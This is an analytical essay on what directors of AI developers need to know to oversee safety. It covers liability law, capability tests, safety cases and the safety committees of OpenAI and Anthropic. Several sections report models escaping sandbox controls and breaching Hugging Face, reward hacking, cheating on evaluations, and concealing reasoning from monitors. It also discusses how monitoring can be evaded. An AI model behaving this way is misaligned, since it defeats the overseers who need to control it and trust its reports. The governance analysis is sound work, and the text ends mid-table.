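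Delaware courts have continued to protect boards that keep themselves informed. The 2021 claim against Boeing's directors survived because, on the facts alleged, the board had no system for hearing about safety. On 13 August 2026 Justice Morgan Zurn dismissed a claim over the 2024 panel blowout. By then the board had its safety committee and was receiving many reports on manufacturing risks. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases* (2026), she held that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized". In these cases the information the board received mattered more than any director's background.

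Zurn also distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh as they see fit, from specific legal obligations, which they may not choose to ignore (Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). An AI developer's directors would therefore be more exposed to liability if they knowingly let the company skip a test required by law than one it had only promised to run. It is still uncertain how Delaware judges would apply this distinction to AI risk. As of May 2026, none had decided an oversight claim about it (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026).

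### The UK, Germany and Australia

In UK law, the standard of care depends partly on a director's own expertise. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, set out in *A company's directors* (2019), requires directors to act with the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person who has the general knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of anyone doing that director's job at that company. This hypothetical person also has any additional general knowledge, skill and experience that the director actually has.

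Expertise can raise the legal standard a director must meet, but a lack of it can't lower the standard below the minimum expected of every director. For example, a historian and a former auditor on the same board might approve accounts that contain a serious error. If any competent director would have spotted it, both have breached their duty. If only someone trained in accounting would have spotted it, only the auditor has. UK companies also can't use a clause in their constitution to excuse directors from negligence, so an honest but careless expert can face greater liability there than in Delaware.

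Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view in its Ision ruling of 20 September 2011, which Leyens lists under the special knowledge of supervisory boards. A supervisory board member with special knowledge from their profession must meet a higher standard of care, but only on matters within that field. A machine-learning researcher on a German supervisory board would have to be more careful than her colleagues when reviewing a model's test results, but not when reviewing a lease.

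Australia's best-known case concerns the minimum standard that every director must meet. The 2007 accounts of the Centro property group classified about A$1.5 billion of one entity's short-term debt, and A$500 million of another's, as long-term. They also left out guarantees worth about US$1.75 billion. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (Middleton, 2011), the Federal Court found that all seven directors had breached their duties by approving the accounts, although they were honest, intelligent and experienced. Justice Middleton held that each director must read and understand the financial statements and pay attention to matters that call for inquiry, even outside their own expertise.

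The ruling limits how far a board can rely on its specialists. Centro had a committee of three directors who oversaw its accounts, but their work did not excuse the other four. Middleton accepted that directors may delegate the preparation of accounts and need not have "infinite knowledge or ability". His reasoning depends on an Australian law that requires directors to declare their opinion of the accounts. Directors have no comparable duty to vouch for a report on an AI model's safety, so a court might demand less of a generalist who misread one.

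### What the safe harbours cover

The SEC foresaw that its 2003 rule on audit committee financial experts might deter candidates, so it included a safe harbour, or protection from a particular legal risk. Naming a director as the committee's financial expert does not make her an expert for any other legal purpose, add to her duties, or reduce those of the other members.

The safe harbour matters most under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over false statements in the documents companies file when they sell securities. Section 11 holds professionals such as auditors responsible as experts for the parts they certify, so without the safe harbour an investor might have argued that the designated director had in effect certified the accounts.

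The SEC's abandoned proposal on cybersecurity expertise included similar protection for the directors a company named.

Under these provisions, being designated an expert does not increase a director's liability, but what she knows still can. No one had officially designated Muoio an expert. Jacobs based his conclusions on Muoio's career and his statements about the price, so a safe harbour like the SEC's would not have helped Muoio.

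### Is the fear justified?

The judgments give expert directors some reason for caution but little reason to refuse a board seat. The court dismissed the oversight claim against Citigroup's financial experts. In Centro, the court refused to relieve the six non-executive directors of liability, but it only made formal declarations against them and ordered them to pay costs, according to Bright Law's *Centro directors penalty (ASIC v Healey)*. The chief executive had to pay A$30,000, and the court barred the chief financial officer from managing companies for two years. Muoio's liability was far larger, but he had voted for a price he had reason to think unfair, while hoping for more work from the buyer.

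A few judgments can't show how often shareholders sue experts or what those experts end up paying. Most such lawsuits settle, and the insurance that companies buy for their directors usually covers much of the cost. Litigation can also take years. Muoio voted in 1998 and learned the outcome in 2004. A director may fear that wait and the damage to her reputation more than the final bill.

Fear of lawsuits seems to have affected how companies label directors more than whom they recruit. It may lead companies to designate only one financial expert, but many more accountants joined audit committees after 2002. Some of the best candidates may still have refused, which would fit Szerwo's view that the rush to recruit diluted the benefit. Directors' pay is a poor guide to how much candidates feared being sued, because committee work also grew after 2002, and the extra hours alone could have raised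 pay.

Lawyers for Centro's directors argued that a strict duty would empty Australia's boardrooms overnight. Justice Middleton disagreed, because directorships are generally well paid and prestigious. His argument is weaker for AI safety researchers, because few people have their skills and a board seat may add little to their standing among other researchers.

### A researcher who says nothing

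Suppose a machine-learning researcher sits on the board of an AI developer. Before a release, managers report that the new model failed nearly every task in a test of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. She notices that the testers gave it one attempt at each task and no software tools, and she knows that models often do much better with several attempts and the right tools. She says nothing and votes for the release. Criminals then use the model in several attacks, and the company loses a great deal of money because of lawsuits and departing customers.

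Shareholders could sue her on the company's behalf. The victims of the attacks could not rely on these duties, because she owes them only to the company and its shareholders. The likely result depends on what she was thinking and where the company is incorporated.

| Why she said nothing | Delaware, with a charter clause | UK |
|---|---|---|
| She overlooked the flaw, though a careful researcher would have seen it | No damages | Probably a breach of care |
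| She saw the flaw and honestly thought it minor | No damages | A breach only if a careful researcher would have disagreed |
| She believed the result was wrong and kept quiet to avoid a row | Possible liability for bad faith | Breach of care |
| She believed the result was wrong and kept quiet to protect a consulting contract | Probable liability for disloyalty | Breach of care and of loyalty |

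Her position in the last row is closest to Muoio's, but the shareholders suing her would have a harder task than his opponents did. No controlling shareholder was buying out the others, so they would need specific facts showing bad faith to reach a trial. Their best evidence would probably be her own words, such as a message telling a friend that the test was worthless.

She might reply that she relied on the company's testers. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's staff for matters within the staff's expertise. The protection would be strong if she had a passing doubt and the testers knew more than she did, but weak if she was the better judge of the test and had already concluded that it was wrong.

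In the UK, shareholders would also have to prove that her silence caused the loss. If the other directors would have released the model anyway, a court might find that she had breached her duty but owed no damages. That defence is harder to make if she was the only director who could have explained the flaw, since the others had no other way to learn of it.

Jacobs said Muoio should have urged the board to reject the price and gone on record as voting against it. The researcher could do the equivalent in a few minutes by asking how many attempts the model had, proposing a second test with tools, and having the minutes record her doubts. If the managers then gave her a reasonable answer and she voted for the release, she would have a good defence in any of these countries, even if the answer later proved wrong.

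## What would a director need to know to challenge an AI developer on safety?

Unlike many directors, the researcher who kept quiet about the cyberattack test could at least see what was wrong with it. How much a director of an AI developer needs to know depends on the decisions she has to judge. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described several such decisions of its own in 2026.

### The decisions that reach a board

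OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. The company promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, and senior managers accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can reverse them. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the committee's chair testified in court that the committee had formally asked for delays to two releases.

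Training also raises questions for directors. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended and accept human oversight. It also estimated that monitoring its models uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

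A director on such a committee may have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether its safeguards are good enough and whether training should continue, and may have to review changes to the company's safety rules. After an accident, she has to judge whether managers have found the cause. At some developers, few of these decisions reach the directors. In 2025, Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and to a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while Google DeepMind sent them to internal councils, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

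### Has the model crossed a threshold?

Testers check for a dangerous ability by giving a model tasks that stand in for the danger, such as breaking into a practice network, and counting its successes. The score depends on how well they draw out the model's best performance (elicitation), which the testers in the cyberattack example did badly.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, treats a one-time test as a "lower-bound" on what a model can do. OpenAI also uses some tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. These positions are consistent only if the testers drew out nearly everything the model could do, and judging whether they did takes a specialist.

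*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety rules of twelve AI developers. Five gave no sign that they tried to match the skill and effort of real attackers when testing models. Seven said little or nothing about how later improvements, such as better tools, could raise a model's abilities.

The wording of a threshold matters as much as the test. OpenAI places a model in its second tier of biological and chemical risk if the model gives novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Any director can ask what counts as meaningful and why the company chose 2021. Public AI systems have improved since then, so the same model would look safer compared with today's tools.

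Only a biologist can judge whether a model's help matters. The model might explain every published step of a procedure but leave out the laboratory skill without which most beginners fail, or it might supply that skill. Similarly, only someone who knows how attackers work can tell whether a test network resembles the "reasonably hardened" targets in the second cyber tier.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. That is a sensible rule, and a director without technical training can check whether managers follow it. She can ask them what test result would have led to the opposite conclusion, because if they can't name one, the test did not affect their decision.

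### Are the safeguards good enough?

One way to answer is with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

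In a safety case for advanced AI, the developer usually argues that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it if it could, or that it is unlikely to try. Better tools can make a claim of inability false after release, even if the model does not change. Safeguards fail if attackers can get round them or staff have switched them off. To show that a model is unlikely to try, testers need to know how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

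Any careful director can follow the structure of a developer's safety argument and ask which assumption would do the most damage if wrong. OpenAI records why it considers a risk acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Directors could ask for those conditions before each decision and check later whether any has arisen. A specialist can also notice a condition that managers left out.

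Stelling and colleagues found that no developer set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Without a standard, managers can describe almost any test result as acceptable. A director without technical knowledge can still ask for a number in advance, but choosing a good one requires that knowledge.

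### When the model itself misbehaves

During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its released models.

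To understand why models might do this, a director needs to know the basics of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A director can learn this idea in an afternoon, but finding the loophole in a particular training run requires a specialist with access to the records.

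Detection is harder to judge, because fewer reported incidents can mean that models have become better at hiding misbehaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other software to check it for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR took some comfort from this, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. A generalist director would probably welcome fewer incidents without asking whether the monitoring still worked.

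METR also cited OpenAI's "extensive monitoring" of the models it used internally, but OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not applied this monitoring to all work in which models used tools. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's admission that the monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the breach. A director could have found this gap by asking what the company did not monitor.

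A director would need more knowledge to judge OpenAI's new monitoring system, which aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. The agents in the July attack took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, or over 200 an hour even if the attack lasted three full days. A security specialist would want to know what a model could reach in that first hour, and whether breaking into one shared service would give it access to others.

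### Investigating an accident

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the breach. A team there noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. Staff linked the activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether the board's committee heard about any of this before the breach.

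Directors can reconstruct who knew what, and who decided to continue, without understanding the software. Former regulators, auditors and airline executives may do this better than machine-learning researchers. But finding the technical cause takes specialists. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the model would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes address the cause (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). It thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work by three people at OpenAI, so a board should treat it as a first look.

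OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident. This is reassuring about the products, but it also means that OpenAI had suitable protection and ran its most dangerous tests without it. The board should ask who made that choice and whether cost or speed played a part.

### Commercial pressure

Developers may loosen their safety rules when competitors move ahead. In 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). When Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy, it also allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without such safeguards. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little danger, but if every company reasons this way, the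 least careful one sets the standard for all.

A director who has worked in any industry under pressure can watch for safety rules being weakened. She can keep old versions of the company's rules and ask managers to justify each change. She can also ask what a delay would cost the company, because the board can learn from an honest answer how much pressure the testers are under. OpenAI planned to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but according to Not For Private Gain it had not done so when it gave its Astra model that label for cyber risk. A diligent director could have caught the missed commitment by reading the framework.

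The subjects divide as follows.

| Subject | What needs a specialist | What any diligent director can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Judging whether testers drew out the model's best performance | Asking about tools, attempts and time |
| Thresholds | Judging whether a test measures the danger | Asking what result would count as crossing |
| Safety cases | Finding a missing assumption | Following the argument and tracking its conditions |
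| Alignment | Tracing behaviour to training, spotting concealment | Why fewer incidents may be bad news |
| Security | Judging what an attacker or a model could reach | Asking what nobody monitors |
| Misuse in biology and cyber | Knowing which step stops most attackers | Asking who the assumed attacker is, and compared with what |
| Statistics | Designing tests and handling related results | Reading a range, and why no failures doesn't mean no risk |
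| Incident investigation | Reading logs and identifying technical causes | Establishing who knew, who decided and when |
| Commercial pressure | Little | Comparing promises with conduct |

One person is unlikely to have all the specialist knowledge. An alignment researcher may know no more biology than a retired banker does.

### A board paper with no failures

Suppose that managers ask the board to approve a release because the model did nothing unauthorised in 50 test runs. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

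p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that misbehaves in 5.8% of runs would pass this test one time in 20. Lower failure rates are much easier to miss.

| True failure rate | Chance of 50 clean runs | Clean runs needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5.8% | 5% | 50 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures daily. If the model passed every test run, a director can estimate the upper limit on its failure rate in her head by dividing three by the number of runs. For 50 runs, that gives 6%.

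Even this limit applies only if the runs resemble real use, and an expert would spend most of her time on that condition.

| Question | Answer that should worry the board | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How many different tasks did you use? | Ten, five times each | If the model acts the same way on every repeat, there are only ten separate results, and the limit rises to 26% |
| How do you detect a failure? | A program does it, and we haven't checked what it misses | If it misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to nearly 12% |
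| Did you run the test more than once? | Five times, and this was the clean batch | A model with a 5% failure rate would produce at least one clean batch in five about a third of the time |
| Could the model tell that it was a test? | It mentioned the test in its reasoning | It may behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching |
| Did it have the access that customers will give it? | No, we kept it offline | It had fewer opportunities to do harm |

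Any director who has studied a little probability can do the arithmetic, and a short briefing would cover the rest. The last two questions are easy to ask, but the answers are hard to follow up. If managers reply that the model "showed no signs" of recognising the test, only a specialist is likely to know how they looked for signs and whether the method works.

### A board paper with three answers

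The second paper concerns a real evaluation. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is not how long the model can run by itself, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported three results.

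| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimates differ so much because the way METR counts cheating can determine whether the model succeeds at a task more than half the time. Suppose that the model tries a task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves the cheating out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. When METR left the cheating out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, so the range for the middle estimate reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

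METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. An expert on the board would first ask which one the managers had used in their summary and why. A summary that gave only 11.3 hours would follow METR's usual method but hide the doubt about the measurement. If the company is deciding whether to trust the model with long projects, counting cheating as failure makes sense, because an employer can't use work that breaks the rules. If it is deciding whether the model is dangerous, cheating may be evidence of ability, since finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is close to what a hacker does.

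She would then ask what METR based its conclusion on, if not these figures. METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores. The judgement may well be right, but a trend is a poor guide to sudden jumps, and the scores came from OpenAI, whose product was under review. The board should worry if managers describe METR's conclusion as fully independent confirmation, or if they argue that an unmeasurable result is no evidence of danger.

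The uncertainty in these estimates has also grown. METR put an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top was eight times the bottom under the usual method and nearly 900 times when cheating was excluded. A director should ask what the company will do if the next model is even harder to measure, and should worry if it plans to use the same test.

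OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Unlike an outside reader, a director can speak to METR's staff without managers in the room. If managers refused, they would repeat a weakness that supervisors criticised at Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk committee never met the chief risk officer alone.

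### Skill at building models and knowledge of how they fail

Machine-learning skill and safety expertise overlap. People who make models more capable are often good at elicitation, so they may be better than a safety specialist at spotting when a test understates a model's ability. They will also understand the three results for Sol more quickly than most directors.

Safety expertise starts with asking how an AI system could cause harm even when its scores are good. It includes knowing how models exploit flaws in their training, how attackers get around safeguards, and what monitoring misses. A researcher can spend a successful career improving scores without having to answer these questions.

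A director who is expert only in capabilities could plausibly repeat the pattern at US banks, where those with more financial experts on their boards lost more in the crisis, though no study has tested this. Such a director knows what the computing power spent on monitoring could otherwise achieve, and what a month's delay would mean for the company's lead. If she knows less about what the monitoring would catch, she will see the drawbacks of caution more clearly than its benefits. Like the bankers who thought almost every deal was doable, she may also trust methods that have worked throughout her career.

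Her colleagues could make this worse by deferring to her, since they might assume that a famous machine-learning researcher is also an expert on AI safety. Gesser, Juergens and Regner, Debevoise & Plimpton lawyers who advise companies in general, warn in *Board Oversight of AI* (2026) that having an AI expert on the board may also reduce the other directors' incentive to learn about AI.

The comparison with banks may not hold. Some of the bank evidence comes from directors who seem to have served shareholders well by accepting risk, and an AI developer's directors may have a different duty. People who build advanced models may also be among the most alarmed by them. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writes that many researchers and leaders in the industry think rapid self-improvement by AI systems is incompatible with safe development. A capabilities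 researcher with that view might be the most effective critic on the board.

Safety expertise doesn't produce precise answers either. Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He describes these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model that can give stable estimates. A board would misuse them by treating them like a bank's loss forecasts. His colleagues would do better to ask what evidence would change his estimates and whether the company is collecting it.

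### What governance researchers propose

Researchers have proposed ways to bring this knowledge to a board. Fan and Nguyen, in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, discuss a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. Schuett, in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, suggests a separate body that could advise the directors, oversee releases, review risk management and hear from whistleblowers. The research agenda *Corporate Governance for Frontier AI Labs* treats the competence of senior managers and directors as an open research question.

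Gesser and colleagues think every director should have basic AI literacy but very few companies need an AI expert on the board. A company whose main product is advanced AI is surely one of those few. Its other directors still need basic literacy, because a specialist who sees a flaw has to persuade them to act on it.

Directors also need a motive to act on what they know, since one who understood the board papers perfectly could still vote for a reckless release. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita has argued that independence from executives and investors is not enough, and that a company with a social goal needs ways to encourage directors to pursue it, possibly including outside scrutiny of their decisions (Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023)).

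The December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues found that few developers had written a strong role for the board into their safety rules. On board oversight, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Anthropic scored 75% on oversight from outside the board, for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both Anthropic scores are for a policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

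These ratings measure documents, and the researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. Naver's 90% came from its rule that the board or its risk committee makes the final decision, although the company scored only 10% overall. OpenAI's 90% came from its committee's power to demand information and reverse decisions, but seven months later its models broke into Hugging Face. Neither score measures whether the directors could have recognised the warnings.

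Most developers also lack the staff who would help a board find out. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. A bank director can compare what the lending managers tell her with what the risk officer and the auditors say. A director at many AI developers would have to do more of that checking herself, which makes her own knowledge matter more.

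## Whom have AI companies put on their boards to oversee safety?

OpenAI's safety committee includes two researchers who study how AI systems fail. Anthropic's committee consists of the chief executive of a drug company and a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. Both companies also choose directors in unusual ways. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's board, and an independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors.

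### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He studies robustness, or how well AI systems hold up when someone tries to make them fail. In 2023 he and his colleagues published an automated method for generating strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. He can therefore draw on that experience when judging claims that a model resists jailbreaks.

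When OpenAI made the committee independent of its managers in September 2024, it named three other members. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora and was once Facebook's chief technology officer. Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led the US National Security Agency. Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony. Nakasone's background suits decisions about cyberattacks, and Seligman's suits inquiries into who knew about a problem and when.

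The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and appoints its board. The Foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose new directors themselves.

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to tell whether a model could threaten the people who built it.

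Unusually for a new director, Christiano wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the committee's other members took the danger seriously. He also wanted outsiders to judge every developer by its verifiable behaviour and results. These public statements would make it hard for him to approve a release he thought unsafe without explaining himself.

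Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group. He can vote in the safety committee on whether to hold back a model, but not when the commercial board decides how much to spend or raise. Those decisions affect safety too, because a delay costs a company more if it has promised investors rapid growth.

Kolter and Christiano can both challenge managers on safety. If one were absent, the other member of the committee could probably still judge whether a test was useful. Neither is a biologist, though, so the committee may depend on OpenAI's staff for expertise on biological weapons.

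OpenAI appointed Christiano two months after its models broke into Hugging Face, and days after it began releasing Astra. Financial companies also added expertise to their boards after IT failures, though mostly among executives. The timing will make his effect harder to measure, because a drop in reported incidents in 2027 might come from repairs OpenAI had already begun, while a rise may mean he helped the company find more of them.

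### Anthropic's safety and risk committee

Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026, before its initial public offering. Its board's safety and risk committee then consisted of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to a Reuters report published by KSL.

Narasimhan trained as a physician and ran drug development at the Swiss company Novartis before becoming its chief executive in 2018. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus bases his relevance to the board on his experience leading a large company in a highly regulated industry. When he joined in April 2026, Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said he had spent years doing what Anthropic thinks about every day, getting powerful new technology to people safely and at scale.

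Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors, and a senior official in the first Trump administration. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reports that he played a key role in taking General Motors public. Daniela Amodei praised his career in technology, public service and governance. He joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, so his experience with a large share sale was probably useful well before he was needed on the safety committee.

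Anthropic's lead independent director is Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. The trust that appointed him in 2025 cited his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing AI's effects on society, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). The published reasons for choosing Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan do not include knowledge of how AI models fail.

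On Anthropic's board, Dario Amodei has that knowledge. He is the chief executive and led research at OpenAI before co-founding the company. But the committee's job is to oversee him and his staff. Although he can explain a flawed test better than anyone else on the board, he also has the most to lose if the board overrules him.

From 2027, independent directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, so shares will make up about three-quarters of their basic pay. Investors usually like this arrangement because it aligns directors' interests with those of shareholders. But it also means that a member of the safety committee could lose money if a release is delayed, unlike the trustees who elect most of the board.

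### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Shareholders still elect the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, so Anthropic added a trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as the company's main innovation.

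Anthropic's trust holds a special share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Public investors therefore can't elect a director without the founders' agreement.

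The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can elect and remove four of the seven directors, who could outvote the other three if they agreed. The trust's influence on a safety decision therefore depends on whom it elects and whether those directors recognise when to use their majority.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The trust's majority also doesn't extend to every committee. Nasdaq exempts companies like Anthropic, where one holder controls the election of directors, from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, which gives an executive a formal part in deciding who joins the board.

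The trustees are supposed to have the expertise that the committee lacks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trust is meant to consist of people who have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company.

The trust appointed three people in 2026, and two of them are still trustees. Ben Bernanke, an economist who joined in July, chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel prize for research on banks and financial crises. He has seen what happens when supervisors and boards misjudge a risk, but Anthropic described his contribution mainly as helping it understand how AI is changing the economy.

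Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined the trust in October. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, served as Harvard's dean of science, and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Daniela Amodei praised his willingness to follow evidence against the prevailing view in his field (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He has also written about how to reproduce research done with AI models that can answer the same question differently each time. METR and other testers face a similar problem, so he is probably the best equipped of the four trustees to question a test result.

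The other two trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security research institute in Washington. None of the four has made a career in AI safety. The fifth seat has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined only in January, left to become an Anthropic executive. Cuéllar is a former California judge who co-led the state's working group on advanced AI models.

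The trust used to have an alignment researcher, Christiano, who was one of its first five trustees in 2023 and left the following year to work on AI safety for the US government. Anthropic's description of the trustees' expertise was accurate while he served, but by late 2026 one seat was vacant and the description no longer fit the remaining trustees as well.

Going public did not change who elects Anthropic's directors. The company sold its shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares began trading on 19 November and closed just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Because Anthropic now has a daily share price and will have to publish regular information about its directors, researchers will be able to study its board in ways they could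 not before.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI

When Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' safety rules in 2025, the boards of these five developers had a smaller formal role in AI safety than OpenAI's board did.

When a board oversees AI risk, it tends to assign the work to a committee with other duties. Microsoft's environmental, social and public policy committee has overseen the company's work on responsible AI. The audit committees of Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, also review major risks. Directors on such committees may spend most of the year on matters unrelated to dangerous models.

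Some of these boards have had members with technical knowledge. Alphabet's chair in 2025, John Hennessy, is a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on processor design. He could follow a presentation on computing power more easily than most directors. But expertise in the hardware that runs AI models would not by itself enable him to judge whether testers had drawn out a model's best performance.

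Shareholders formally elect these directors, but the founders of Alphabet and Meta hold more than half the votes, and Elon Musk controls xAI. These founders can keep or remove any director. A safety specialist on one of these boards could question the founder's decisions only as long as the founder tolerated it. Microsoft and Nvidia have no controlling shareholder, so their directors depend more on nomination by the board and support from large investors.

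### Who brings what

The table sorts the people who oversee safety at OpenAI and Anthropic by their main professional background. An asterisk marks members OpenAI named in September 2024.

| Background | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and machine learning | Kolter, Christiano | None | None |
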